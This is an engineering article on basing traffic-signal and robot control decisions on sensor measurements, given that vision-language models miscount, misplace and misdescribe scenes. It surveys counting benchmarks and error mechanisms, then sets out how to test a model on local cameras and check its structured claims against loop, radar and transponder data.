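# Basing decisions on sensor measurements when a vision-language model misdescribes the scene

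## What the model describes, what the sensors measure and what decides

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers now combine VLMs with machines that act on the physical world, such as traffic signals, cars and robot arms. These machines also have instruments that measure the scene directly, including wire loops that count vehicles, radars that measure distance and gauges that measure gripper force. The model's description sometimes conflicts with these measurements. TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), a press summary of a survey on robot security, points out that an error that produces misinformation in a chatbot may cause a collision in an autonomous vehicle.

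An intersection with traffic signals illustrates the problem. Cameras on each approach send images to a vision-language model (VLM), which outputs a description of the scene in sentences or filled-in fields. Wire loops under the road count vehicles as they enter and leave each approach. A controller, the component that issues the final action, picks the next phase. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a phase as a set of movements that do not conflict and can therefore have green together. At 08:15, the VLM's description lists four cars waiting in the north lane when there are actually seven.

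If the controller reads only the loops, the wrong claim cannot affect the signal. If it instead takes its counts from the description and gives green to the longer queue, north or east, the error reverses the choice only when five or six cars wait in the east. With three or fewer there, north gets green whether its count is four or seven, and with eight or more, east does. With exactly four or seven in the east, one of the north counts produces a tie and the other a clear result. Tests run only with quiet cross streets would therefore miss the error's effect.

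A miscount affects green time more. If the controller allots two seconds per waiting car, with a ten-second minimum, seven cars should get fourteen seconds. If the count is four instead, they get only the ten-second minimum, so five cars clear and two stay behind. The direction of the error also matters, and this one is an undercount. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of learned signal control, reports that the designers of the adaptive controller SURTRAC considered overestimated queues acceptable because they give the algorithm buffer time, and that another group found that moderate overestimates improved control.

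In some systems, the description only selects which controller will act and doesn't set any timings. A count that is off by three usually won't change that selection, but a missed ambulance may.

### From image to text

In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) describe how most current VLMs combine a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. Google's Gemma 3 is the worked example here, with numbers from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

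1. Software resizes the camera frame to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That gives a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information from other patches.
3. Averaging shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 vectors. These are the visual tokens.
4. A linear projection converts the visual tokens to the vector length that the language model uses.
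5. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the prompt (tokens of text are words or pieces of words) and generates its answer one token at a time.

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous visual tokens, writes the last step as a product of probabilities:

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p\left(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1}\right)$$

Here $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the text tokens of the prompt, and $Y$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. Each factor is the probability of the next token given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. The word "four" enters the description because it was a probable continuation at that point. The procedure does not require the model to find every car and add them up, although training can push it that way. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes counting data in which the model also marks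 objects with boxes or points. From such marks, a second program can at least identify which cars were included in the total.

Resolution also limits what the model can describe. Each of Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels in the resized image. A distant car 60 pixels wide in a 1920 × 1080 frame shrinks to 28 pixels, half the width of a square. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the fixed input size can lead to "small objects disappearing" and describes a remedy that cuts the image into crops and encodes each one separately. In Gemma 4, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the maximum number of visual tokens can be set to one of five values from 70 to 1,120, and the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate image encoder. More tokens may well help the model detect the distant car, but its output would still be a description in words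 rather than a measurement.

The model's description has the same form whether the cars stand in full sun or behind a lorry in the rain. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that attributes invented content to excessive reliance on the language prior, the patterns of wording that the model learned from text, while the image has less influence as the answer gets longer. A fluent description of an intersection can therefore draw heavily on what such descriptions usually contain.

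Asking the model how sure it is may not reveal its mistakes. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested this with Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on food photographs that he degraded in six ways. Mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, while accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.22 in severe low light. The average probability of the generated tokens was a better guide under strong glare, where it was higher for the correct answer than for the wrong one in 91% of pairs, compared with 69% for stated confidence and 50% by chance. That comparison rests on about thirteen wrong answers, and in severe low light the token probability was no longer distinguishable from chance either.

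Larger models and special training have not clearly solved this. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on mathematical problems with images. When the model's reasoning included a phrase such as "let me recheck", its confidence before and after differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. When they replaced the model's written account of the image with a different one, its confidence barely changed in about 40% of samples. *VL-Calibration* (2026) had proposed a training method that separates visual confidence from reasoning confidence, on the view that language habits hide visual uncertainty. Yang and colleagues repeated the replacement test on a model trained that way, and the share of samples in which confidence barely changed rose to 82–90%. None of these experiments involved traffic. Even a reliable confidence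 score would give only the chance that "four" is right, but a controller needs information about whether the true number could be seven.

### The sensor state

A road loop is a much simpler device. A vehicle's metal changes the loop's inductance, and the circuit registers "occupied" or "unoccupied". *Measuring Traffic* (2008) describes how California's detectors convert this signal every 30 seconds into a vehicle count and the percentage of time a vehicle covered the loop. Measuring speed directly with loops requires two of them, a known distance apart, and uses the delay between their signals.

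A sensor state collects such numbers in a table and attaches to each one its unit, the time of measurement, an uncertainty and a flag for validity. For the intersection at 08:15:32 it might look like this, with invented values:

| Quantity | Value | Time of measurement | Uncertainty | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in north lane (entries minus exits) | 7 vehicles | 08:15:31 | ±1 vehicle | yes |
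| Flow into north lane | 480 vehicles/h | 08:15:00–08:15:30 | ±120 vehicles/h | yes |
| Occupancy of north stop-line loop | 93% | 08:15:00–08:15:30 | ±3 percentage points | yes |
| Mean speed on south approach | 46 km/h | 08:15:00–08:15:30 | ±3 km/h | yes |
| Vehicles in east lane (entries minus exits) | 0 vehicles | 08:11:04 | unknown | no |

A program that read only the zero in the last row would treat the east approach as empty, when its detector has reported nothing for more than four minutes. *Measuring Traffic* warns that loop data are often missing or invalid and that a loop can fail while still reporting values. The 480 vehicles per hour in the flow row equals four vehicles in half a minute, so missing one car lowers the figure by 120.

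Engineers estimate a detector's uncertainty by comparing its readings with a trusted reference. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) draws realistic errors for one type of detector from a field evaluation of this kind, which Middleton and colleagues published in 2000. It does this for speed in every 30-second reading and for counts in every 15-minute total. An engineer can thus state a detector's likely error before the next reading arrives. VLMs can be tested the same way, and published error rates exist, but those rates are specific to the images and conditions of the test.

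The figure of seven vehicles may also be wrong. It is a running total of entries minus exits, so the error from every missed car stays in the count until somebody resets it. Accuracy also depends on where the loops are placed. *Parallel Closed-Loop Connected Vehicle Simulator for Large-Scale Transportation Network Management* (2018) notes that loops at the stop line are often 40 to 50 feet long, with adjacent lanes tied to a single output, so several vehicles can register as one. A detection from such a loop is good evidence that somebody is waiting, but it is a poor guide to the number of vehicles.

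### Three kinds of fact

For counts, speeds, distances and positions, the sensors are usually more reliable than the model. "Usually" understates the case for a loop detector in good order and overstates it for a video detector at night. *The Real Deal* reports that video and radar detection lose accuracy in bad weather, and that video detectors are also inaccurate at night and on high-speed roads.

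An inductive loop is less sensitive to weather, but it answers only the question that its circuit can register.

Loops count vehicles accurately but often have trouble distinguishing their types, according to *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Traffic Monitoring System* (2020). Some methods do better. *Intelligent Traffic Monitoring Systems for Vehicle Classification* (2019), a survey, lists a single-loop method that separated long vehicles from ordinary cars with 99.4% accuracy. But length does not distinguish an ambulance on a call from a delivery van. Loops also cannot detect a police officer waving traffic through a red light. They would correctly record vehicles crossing on red, and a program without the context might treat the record as a detector fault. A VLM can supply the missing fact, but because the loops do not measure it, the sensor state often contains nothing that could confirm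 or refute it.

Neither the VLM nor the sensors directly provide predictions about what other people will do. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 60 metres from the stop line when the signal turns yellow, a driver with a reaction time of one second who brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 46 metres to stop. The measured speed and distance therefore establish that the driver can stop, but whether the driver will do so remains a forecast, even when the VLM reports a clue such as a turn indicator or a swerve.

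### Two meanings of "grounding"

Most VLM researchers use "grounding" to mean tying words to parts of an image. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define visual grounding as the ability to locate the objects, regions or concepts that a text refers to. Qwen3-VL, for example, can answer with a box or a point in image coordinates. In control system design, "grounding" can instead mean making a decision depend on measured facts. The word has this second meaning below, except in the phrase "visual grounding".

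A VLM can have excellent visual grounding for every car it mentions and still miss others. It might draw accurate boxes around four cars but miss three more behind a lorry, and a signal timed on its answer would be wrong. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit also report a finding that training on visual grounding did not causally reduce invented objects. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses of grounding and concentrate on how a system's internal states come to refer to things in the world. A traffic engineer can leave that question open, because a controller that reads the loop count depends on the measurement whatever the VLM's words mean.

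### What issues the action

Three types of controller recur in systems of this kind.

A fixed rule computes the action from its inputs using a formula that an engineer wrote in advance, as Webster's method does for signal timings. Anyone with the formula and the inputs can work out the result by hand.

A reinforcement learning policy is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. For example, the routine policy of Wang and colleagues takes flow, occupancy and signal status over five time steps as input, and its reward rises as the average queue shrinks.

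Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the machine to plan a short trajectory, such as the next few seconds of steering and braking, that minimizes an objective function within its constraints. It carries out the first step, measures again and makes a new plan.

All three types of controller can run on measurements alone, and each can also take a VLM's claims as input, so the type of controller does not determine how much a wrong description can affect its decisions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes directly from images and instructions to actions, so it lacks the boundary between describing and deciding where a check would most obviously go.

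At the intersection, the loops are the better source for the number of waiting cars, while the VLM may be the only source for the ambulance. Suppose the VLM reports an ambulance at the north stop line, but the loop beneath that spot reads "unoccupied". The model may have described a vehicle that isn't there, or the loop may have failed. The controller has to pick a phase within seconds, so the designer must decide in advance, for every fact that a decision needs, which source has authority and what happens when the sources disagree.

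## How vision-language models miscount and misdescribe scenes

Counting a queue of seven cars as four would be an unusually large error for a current VLM on a clear photograph, but counting it as six would not. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed nine VLMs photographs from PixMo-Count, each containing 2 to 10 objects, and asked for a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count for 92.2% of the photographs and Grok 4.5 for 58.9%. On photographs with seven objects, the models' average errors ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 objects.

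Longer queues are harder to count. The same researchers sorted photographs from FSC-147, a set of crowded images in which a dot marks every object, by the true count. The table gives the share of exact answers for five of the models, with the mean absolute error (MAE, the average difference between the answer and the true count) in brackets. Each cell is based on 20 or 40 photographs.

| Model | 8–15 objects | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
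|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% (3.5) | 75% (0.3) | 40% (2.4) | 45% (3.8) | 20% (6.2) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% (2.5) | 70% (1.1) | 47.5% (2.0) | 32.5% (4.2) | 22.5% (5.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% (2.4) | 30% (1.6) | 20% (4.5) | 5% (14.1) | 5% (12.3) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% (2.5) | 27.5% (2.7) | 15% (4.1) | 10% (12.6) | 2.5% (18.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5% (31.8) | 22.5% (2.4) | 17.5% (4.0) | 10% (9.6) | 10% (11.0) |

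When a scene has more objects than a model can count exactly, the model mostly undercounts, so a traffic signal that relied on its count would give too little green time. Flash-Lite's 31.8 in the bottom row is an exception. An undercount of 8 to 15 objects can be off by at most 15, so some of Flash-Lite's answers must have been far too high.

Models count more accurately in cleaner images. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count at least 80% of the time for black dots on a white background, up to about 150 dots. It was exact only about half the time on the FSC-147 photographs, which never show more than 80 objects. A vendor's accuracy figure from simple test images is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will count objects on a wet road at dusk.

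In *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 2,600 rendered five-second videos of identical cubes or spheres, with 100 videos for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50. Each model received ten frames per video. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact count 27.6% of the time, while people who saw the same frames averaged 90.8% on a subset. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 95% at five objects to 7% at twenty, but its misses averaged only 1.7 objects. Under the earlier rule of two seconds of green per car, a miss of that size would change the green light by 3.4 seconds, which many intersections could tolerate.

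Accuracy did not always fall smoothly as the count rose. The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video was right on 95% of the videos with twenty objects and 94% of those with fifty, yet it never answered "forty". Five numbers made up 80% of its answers, and it scored well when the true count was one of them. GPT-5.4 showed a milder version of this pattern, answering 39 far more often than the numbers on either side. Either model would be a poor fit for a controller with a threshold at 40 vehicles. Most test sets would not reveal this problem, because the median true count was never above five in the nine earlier video benchmarks that Chapus and colleagues surveyed.

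### How far the figures carry over

Much of this evidence concerns open-weight or lightweight models, and none of it covers the flagships released in September 2026. Results vary so much among the tested models that one model's result is nearly useless for predicting another's. Model size is also a poor predictor of performance. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video scored 12.7 points below its smaller version, partly because it gave no number for almost a third of the videos.

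The pattern of these errors probably carries over to other models more reliably than their size. All nine models that Jia and colleagues tested, including the two strongest Gemini models, were exactly right less often on crowded photographs, and both proprietary models that Chapus and colleagues tested showed irregular preferences for certain numbers. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to count higher before it fails, but unwise to assume that it no longer fails or that it fails at the same point.

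### Where the right number gets lost

A wrong count could arise in at least three places. The image encoder may not separate the objects (recognition), the language model may lack a usable representation of how many there are (numerosity), or it may have that representation and still produce the wrong word (articulation). Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small VLM to tell these apart. Its images were Go boards with black stones to count and white stones as distractors. They trained it to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in images.

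The trained model counted perfectly up to 49 stones and dropped to zero at 50, though it handled 50 to 99 without error in text. To find out whether the stones had registered at all, the researchers trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, on the encoder's output. For each of the 361 points on the board, the probe decides from that point's vector $z_i$ whether a black stone is there. Adding up its decisions gives what they call the hidden number:

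$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

If $N_G$ is the true count and $N_P$ is the model's answer, then $|N_H - N_G|$ measures the error from the encoder and $|N_H - N_P|$ measures the error introduced after it. The first error stayed at about zero up to 120 stones, while the second rose abruptly at 50. Within the trained range, masking one to five of the vectors that the probe had marked as stones lowered the answer by exactly that number, so the model was using those vectors to count.

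That rules out recognition as the cause, at least on a Go board. To test numerosity, Pang and colleagues asked the model whether a board and a string of characters contained the same number of items. With 50 to 99 stones, it answered correctly more than 70% of the time, against 50% by guessing, although it could not name any of those quantities. The fault therefore lay mainly in articulation. They report the same main fault in Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 stones, along with some noise in recognition and numerosity.

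Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They tested seven VLMs on images of up to nine coloured squares, circles, triangles and stars. Performance varied with the shape, its colour, its position and the other shapes nearby. They also took a model's internal vectors after each layer and trained a simple classifier to recover the true count from them. If the classifier succeeds at a given layer, information about the count is still present there.

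The information was still present in the last layer, and the errors came from the output layer, the final step that turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. Alghisi and colleagues then retrained only the output layer. Accuracy rose by up to 21% on the synthetic images and also improved consistently on real photographs.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can try this repair with little effort, but it usually isn't possible on a proprietary model reached only through an interface. I don't think either study proves that VLMs perceive traffic well, because Pang and colleagues made each stone exactly the size of an image patch and let none overlap, while Alghisi and colleagues drew flat shapes. An output layer cannot recover a car hidden behind a lorry. A controller also receives the model's text, so it cannot use a correct number that exists only in the activations.

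### Counting what is usual

Some miscounts happen because an object has an unusual number of parts, not because the parts are hard to count. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary picture and one with an altered number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Across 16 VLMs, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%.

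In 77% of the wrong answers, the model gave the usual number for that kind of thing, whereas poor counting would have scattered the errors over neighbouring values. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open-weight Gemma 4 31B at 64.6%. A test made up only of ordinary pictures would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for this purpose.

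Models made more errors when a part was missing than when one was added. They gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed something, compared with 22–36% when the researchers had added something. This difference should worry anyone who needs a model to notice that something is missing, such as the light from a failed signal lamp or a barrier arm that has broken off. Alzahrani and colleagues did not test such scenes, and their pictures show parts of a single subject, which is quite different from cars in a lane. But a camera pointed at the same intersection all year also records a very familiar subject.

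None of the remedies improved accuracy much. Telling the models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what was visible raised it by 4.3 percentage points on average. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised it by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word ("animal" for "parrot") had almost no effect, which suggests that the picture itself triggers the expectation.

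### Marks, crops and what a total conceals

Jia and colleagues gave VLMs tools for keeping count, much as a person who loses count starts pointing at the objects. The model could place a numbered mark at any coordinate, look at the marked image, enlarge a region, grey out objects already counted or lay a grid over the picture. The tools contained no detector, so the model had to specify where to draw and crop.

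On 143 images, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact count 32.2% of the time when answering directly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 25.2% of the time. The images were 68 dot arrays with 5 to 60 dots and 75 FSC-147 photographs with 8 to 80 objects, so these figures do not measure accuracy on ordinary small counts. Marking raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy only slightly, to 35.7%, and cropping alone lowered it to 25.2%.

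Flash-Lite did improve, scoring 39.9% with marks and 45.5% with marks and a grid, but the improvement came from the dots. On a separate selection of 100 FSC-147 photographs, it scored 22% with marks and 23% without, while an instruction to reason step by step in words raised its score to 41%. Across the nine models, no tool reliably improved counting on those crowded photographs.

A model's exact score can improve while its average error gets worse. With marking, Qwen3-VL-32B's exact score rose by 3.5 points on the 143 images, but its MAE rose from 6.1 to 23.3. The model sometimes kept listing coordinates across the picture long after there were no objects left to mark. A controller that adopted marking to improve the exact score would have recorded a few enormous queues that did not exist.

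Marks are more useful as a record. The researchers paired each mark with the nearest available true object, within a distance limit that depended on how tightly the objects were packed. They called an unpaired mark a duplicate if it was close to an object that already had a mark, and a phantom if it wasn't close to any object. An object without a mark was an omission. For every 100 objects in the dots and photographs combined, Gemini 3.7 Flash omitted 14.5 and placed 12.6 phantoms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted 22.1 and placed 22.4 phantoms. Both models rarely placed duplicates.

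Missed objects and extra marks can cancel out in a count. In a photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro at first answered 32. After three rounds of marking the logs, it gave the correct total of 46, but it had missed two logs, marked one twice and put one mark where there was no log. Such errors are harmless when only the total matters, as in setting the length of a traffic light's green phase, but not when a robot must reach for a particular log.

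These rates mix failure to notice an object with failure to point at it accurately. Claude Sonnet 5 placed no mark within the distance limit for 78 objects in 100, yet its direct counts were often close. Many of its marks landed too far from their objects, and each of these counted as both an omission and a phantom. When Jia and colleagues widened the limit by half, omissions fell to 67 in 100.

The researchers also tested whether the model's answer depends on its marks by secretly deleting one correct mark before returning the image. Gemini 3.7 Flash restored the mark in 84% of cases, but GPT-5 mini in only 33%. The audit measures how often a model marks objects that aren't there when it has been told what to look for, such as apples. Reporting an ambulance in a free description of an empty road is a different error, so the audit's rates shouldn't be used for rare events.

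### Left, right and distance

Evidence on positions is more limited, and no single percentage summarizes it. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about 66 spatial relations in photographs. It compared a plain question with instructions to find the two objects, check only the evidence for the stated relation and then decide. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 43 percentage points from the instructions, so it cannot have scored above 57% without them. The other models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly. With 100 items per model, only Gemini's change is clearly larger than chance variation.

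An average over 66 relations does not give an error rate for telling left from right. A mirror test is slightly more relevant. Flipping a picture horizontally swaps left and right without changing the number of objects, yet Flash-Lite gave the same count for a picture and its mirror image only 36.4% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 67.8% of the time. These results show that the models' counts depend on orientation when they should not, but they do not show that the models confuse left and right.

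Some position errors come from the interface. In a pilot run, Jia and colleagues asked Flash-Lite for pixel coordinates, but it returned coordinates on its usual scale of 0 to 1,000. On an image 768 pixels wide, every mark landed too near the top left corner. When shown the result, the model returned the same wrong points four times. An engineer who saw only the output might have concluded that the model was inventing objects.

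Neither counting benchmarks nor orderings such as "the van is nearer than the bus" give a distance error in metres. VLMs that steer without task-specific training have misjudged distances and failed to mirror their actions when left and right were swapped, so a test plan needs separate rows for distance error and left-right consistency.

### A right description and a wrong decision

A model may list everything in a scene correctly and still not use the list when it makes a decision. Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. The sensible response is to name the candidates or ask which one is meant. When asked plainly, five VLMs gave one confident answer in 95.8–100% of the 457 ambiguous cases from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

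Even when the models first had to list the visible candidates, four of them still often settled on one answer: Mistral Small 3.2 did so 85% of the time, GLM-4.6V 62%, GPT-5.4 mini 54.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 48.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 10% of the time. In the paper's abstract, the figure of over 95% applies to models that had listed the candidates correctly, but in its results that figure applies to the plain question.

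With marks drawn on the candidates but no instructions for using them, four of the five models still gave a single answer in 90–100% of ambiguous cases. Adding a procedure (inspect the candidates, judge whether exactly one fits, then decide) lowered that rate to 12% or less for all five models on the COCO images. The procedure worked less well on a second set of photographs, where Gemini still gave a single answer in 38% of ambiguous cases, compared with 25% when told only to list the candidates.

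Dai and colleagues call their family of such procedures SRT, for state, relevance and target, and found that using the wrong one can do harm. For pictures of objects undergoing a physical change, 86.1% of answers were correct when the instructions matched the exact distinction at issue, such as whether a tool had touched the object yet, compared with 29.4% without that match. The researchers took the right distinction from the answer key, but a deployed system would have to identify it without one.

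In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) looked for the same break inside the model. They built a grid game in which two agents hold levers that keep gates open while a third walks through. The VLM gets several frames and answers whether a lever holder saw the crossing and whether that holder should now let go. In four small open-weight models, a linear probe on the activations was 78–94% accurate at detecting whether the holder had seen the crossing.

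The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. This shifted answers about what the holder had seen by 15 percentage points in Qwen2-VL and 33 in Gemma 4. Answers about what to do shifted by zero points in Qwen2-VL and five in Gemma 4. All four models recommended holding on to the lever whatever had happened.

I find this only suggestive, because when the crossing took place out of the holder's view, the models correctly answered even the question about seeing in only 2–31% of cases, so their spoken description was often wrong too. The models' activations contained the fact, but neither answer reliably reflected it. Still, together with the car-colour experiment, this is evidence against certifying a model's description in a safety case and assuming that the action follows. A driving model might write "pedestrian crossing from the left" and accelerate,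 and a robot may carry on as though it still held an object it had dropped.

### Measuring the error on the system's own cameras

Published rates depend so heavily on the model and the images that the designer has to measure local ones. For each test image, a person marks every vehicle with a point, so that errors can be sorted into omissions, duplicates and phantoms, as Jia and colleagues did. But that person cannot mark a car hidden by the lorry, so finding the number actually present requires a second camera at another angle or a loop total that somebody has just reset. Keeping both references makes it possible to separate what the camera could not show from what the model got wrong.

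Frames drawn at random will mostly show short queues in daylight, so the average accuracy will hide how the model performs with fifteen cars in the rain. The test set should instead have equal numbers of images for every count or count range, as CountVideoBench does. Four count ranges, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion make 36 combinations. With 100 images for each and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy for each combination by about 8 points either way, so 3,600 images is a reasonable start. The images should come from separate moments, because a hundred consecutive frames of one queue amount to little more than one observation.

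For each image $i$ with true count $c_i$ and reported count $\hat{c}_i$, the error is $e_i = \hat{c}_i - c_i$. Bias and spread over the $n$ images in a cell are then

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - b)^2}$$

An invented example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge how well a model counts. Five images each contain seven cars. Model A answers 6, 5, 6, 7, 5 and model B answers 7, 10, 4, 7, 7. B is exactly right three times and A once, but both have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.2. A's errors have a bias of −1.2 and a spread of 0.8, so adding one car to each answer removes most of the bias. B's errors have a spread of 2.1 and no bias, because it counts three cars too many in one image and three too few in another, so adding a constant would not help.

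Several other things belong in the record:

- the full list of answers for each true count, which exposes favourite numbers near a threshold
- the largest errors in each cell, since a single runaway answer can matter more than the average
- how often the model gives no usable number, kept apart from wrong numbers
- left-right claims on each image and its mirror image, where the side should change and the count should not
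- distance claims against a range sensor, in metres and by distance band
- scenes in which something usual is missing, such as a coned-off lane or a dark signal lamp

Each image should go through the model at least twice. Even with random sampling turned off, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated its count on only 40% of dot arrays when it marked them in the same order again, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 87%. The exact model version should also be recorded, because an error profile does not transfer to a replacement model. The provider withdrew Qwen3-VL-32B while Jia and colleagues were revising their paper.

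Testing a model's claims about rare objects takes far more images than testing its counts. If a model reports no ambulances in 300 independent images of empty approaches, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence. At one description every ten seconds, a 1% rate would produce between three and four false ambulance reports an hour. Missed ambulances need a separate test on images that contain an ambulance, both partly hidden and in full view, by day and by night.

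When the model also recommends an action, one reviewer should label the stated reason and another should label the action, without seeing each other's labels. Comparing the labels gives a separate count of cases with a correct reason but a wrong action. Better image descriptions will not fix these cases.

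## Building the sensor state and checking the model's claims against it

A controller needs only a few facts about the scene, and the designer can list them by checking what each decision depends on. At the intersection, the decision to end the north green depends on how many vehicles remain in the north lane, whether anyone is waiting in the east and whether an approaching car can still stop. The decision to interrupt the normal sequence depends on whether an ambulance is on a call. The colour of the cars affects neither decision, so the designer leaves it off the list even if the VLM describes it well.

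Each fact then gets one authoritative source, and the controller uses that source's value whenever it is valid. One possible allocation, with invented limits, looks like this:

| Fact | Authoritative source | Unit and frame | Maximum age | Use of the VLM's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in north lane | entry and exit loops | vehicles between the two loops | 2 s | comparison only |
| Vehicle at north stop line | stop-line loop | yes or no | 1 s | comparison only |
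| Position of approaching car | radar | metres from the stop line, along the lane | 0.3 s | none |
| Ambulance on a call | transponder receiver | yes or no, by approach | 2 s | supporting evidence |
| Officer directing traffic | VLM | yes or no, by approach | 10 s | only source |

The transponder is a radio unit in the ambulance that identifies it to a receiver at the signal.

The third column needs more care than it usually gets. "Vehicles between the two loops" and "vehicles waiting" are different quantities because only the first includes moving cars. "Left" can mean left in the image or the approaching driver's left, which are opposite sides when the camera faces the traffic.

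A reading's maximum age is the largest error the decision can tolerate divided by the fastest rate at which the quantity changes. If a queue discharges one car every two seconds and the controller can tolerate an error of one car, the count expires after two seconds. A car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) covers four metres in 0.3 seconds, so a tolerance of four metres gives the limit in the radar row. A program sets the validity flag to "no" when a reading passes its maximum age, the instrument reports a fault, or the value is impossible, such as a negative count.

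It is easy to mistake a command for a measurement and enter it in this table. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, describes this error in RoboTwin 2.0, whose scoring programs determine whether a gripper is open from the last commanded value. That value must exceed 0.8 to count as a release. In one task, the program returns failure as long as the command is 0.7, even though the cup stands correctly on its coaster and the arm has left. The program can also register a release too early, on the first simulation step after the open command, while the fingers are still closed on the object. At an intersection, the equivalent mistake would be to treat the command "north green" as proof that the lamp is lit.

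### Turning the description into checkable claims

The caption "A short queue has formed to the north" could describe three cars or six. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that exact matching is infeasible for open-ended descriptions of driving scenes because differently worded captions can be equally valid. The VLM should therefore fill in fields: the lane (from a fixed list), the number of vehicles between the stop line and a marked point, whether there is an ambulance (yes, no or cannot tell), and the camera frame's identifier.

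*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a VLM that reviews robot actions. The model must return exactly the requested fields in JSON, a structured text format, and use an empty value where it has nothing to enter. It can give one answer for progress that the images don't fully establish and another for records with no physical objective to assess. When a gripper closes, the model must judge whether the gripper visibly captured and kept the object, "not merely closed fingers". The model must also treat text inside an image as evidence rather than an instruction, which would matter at an intersection where somebody holds up a sign.

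Fields make errors easier to find, but a model that miscounts in a sentence will probably miscount in a field too. The "cannot tell" option helps only if the model uses it, and the models that Dai and colleagues tested gave one confident answer to nearly every ambiguous question. Local tests should include images where a person could not tell the answer, and record how often the model chooses "cannot tell".

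A program then looks up the measurement for each field and records one of three results:

- **Accept**: a valid measurement of the same quantity agrees with the claim.
- **Reject**: a valid measurement of the same quantity disagrees with it.
- **Uncheckable**: no instrument measures the quantity, or the measurement is invalid or too old.

The log should record why each "uncheckable" claim could not be checked. A claim about a police officer will always be uncheckable at this intersection, but a vehicle count that stays uncheckable for an hour means a loop needs repair. The designer also has to decide in advance what the program may do in response to each kind of uncheckable claim. A reported officer might justify alerting a human operator but not changing the lights. If the program passes on every claim that nothing contradicts, it will pass on every uncheckable claim, even though no sensor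 evidence supports it.

Maps and traffic rules can provide more checks. For example, a map can show that a claim about cars in a left-turn lane is wrong because the road has no such lane. Asking a VLM to verify its own description is a weaker check. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) calls this approach promising where no ground truth is available, but warns that the model acting as judge can hallucinate too.

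### The same lane at the same moment

Some disagreements arise because the loops and the camera cover different stretches of road. Suppose the entry loop is 90 metres from the stop line and the loops have counted nine cars in a standing queue. At about 7.5 metres per car, the queue is about 68 metres long. If the camera shows only the last 45 metres, six is the correct count for the VLM to report. In local tests this looks like undercounting, because the counts match for short queues and the VLM's count is too low for long ones. Comparing the VLM's count with the cars visible in the frame, as well as with the loop total, distinguishes a limited camera view from a real miscount.

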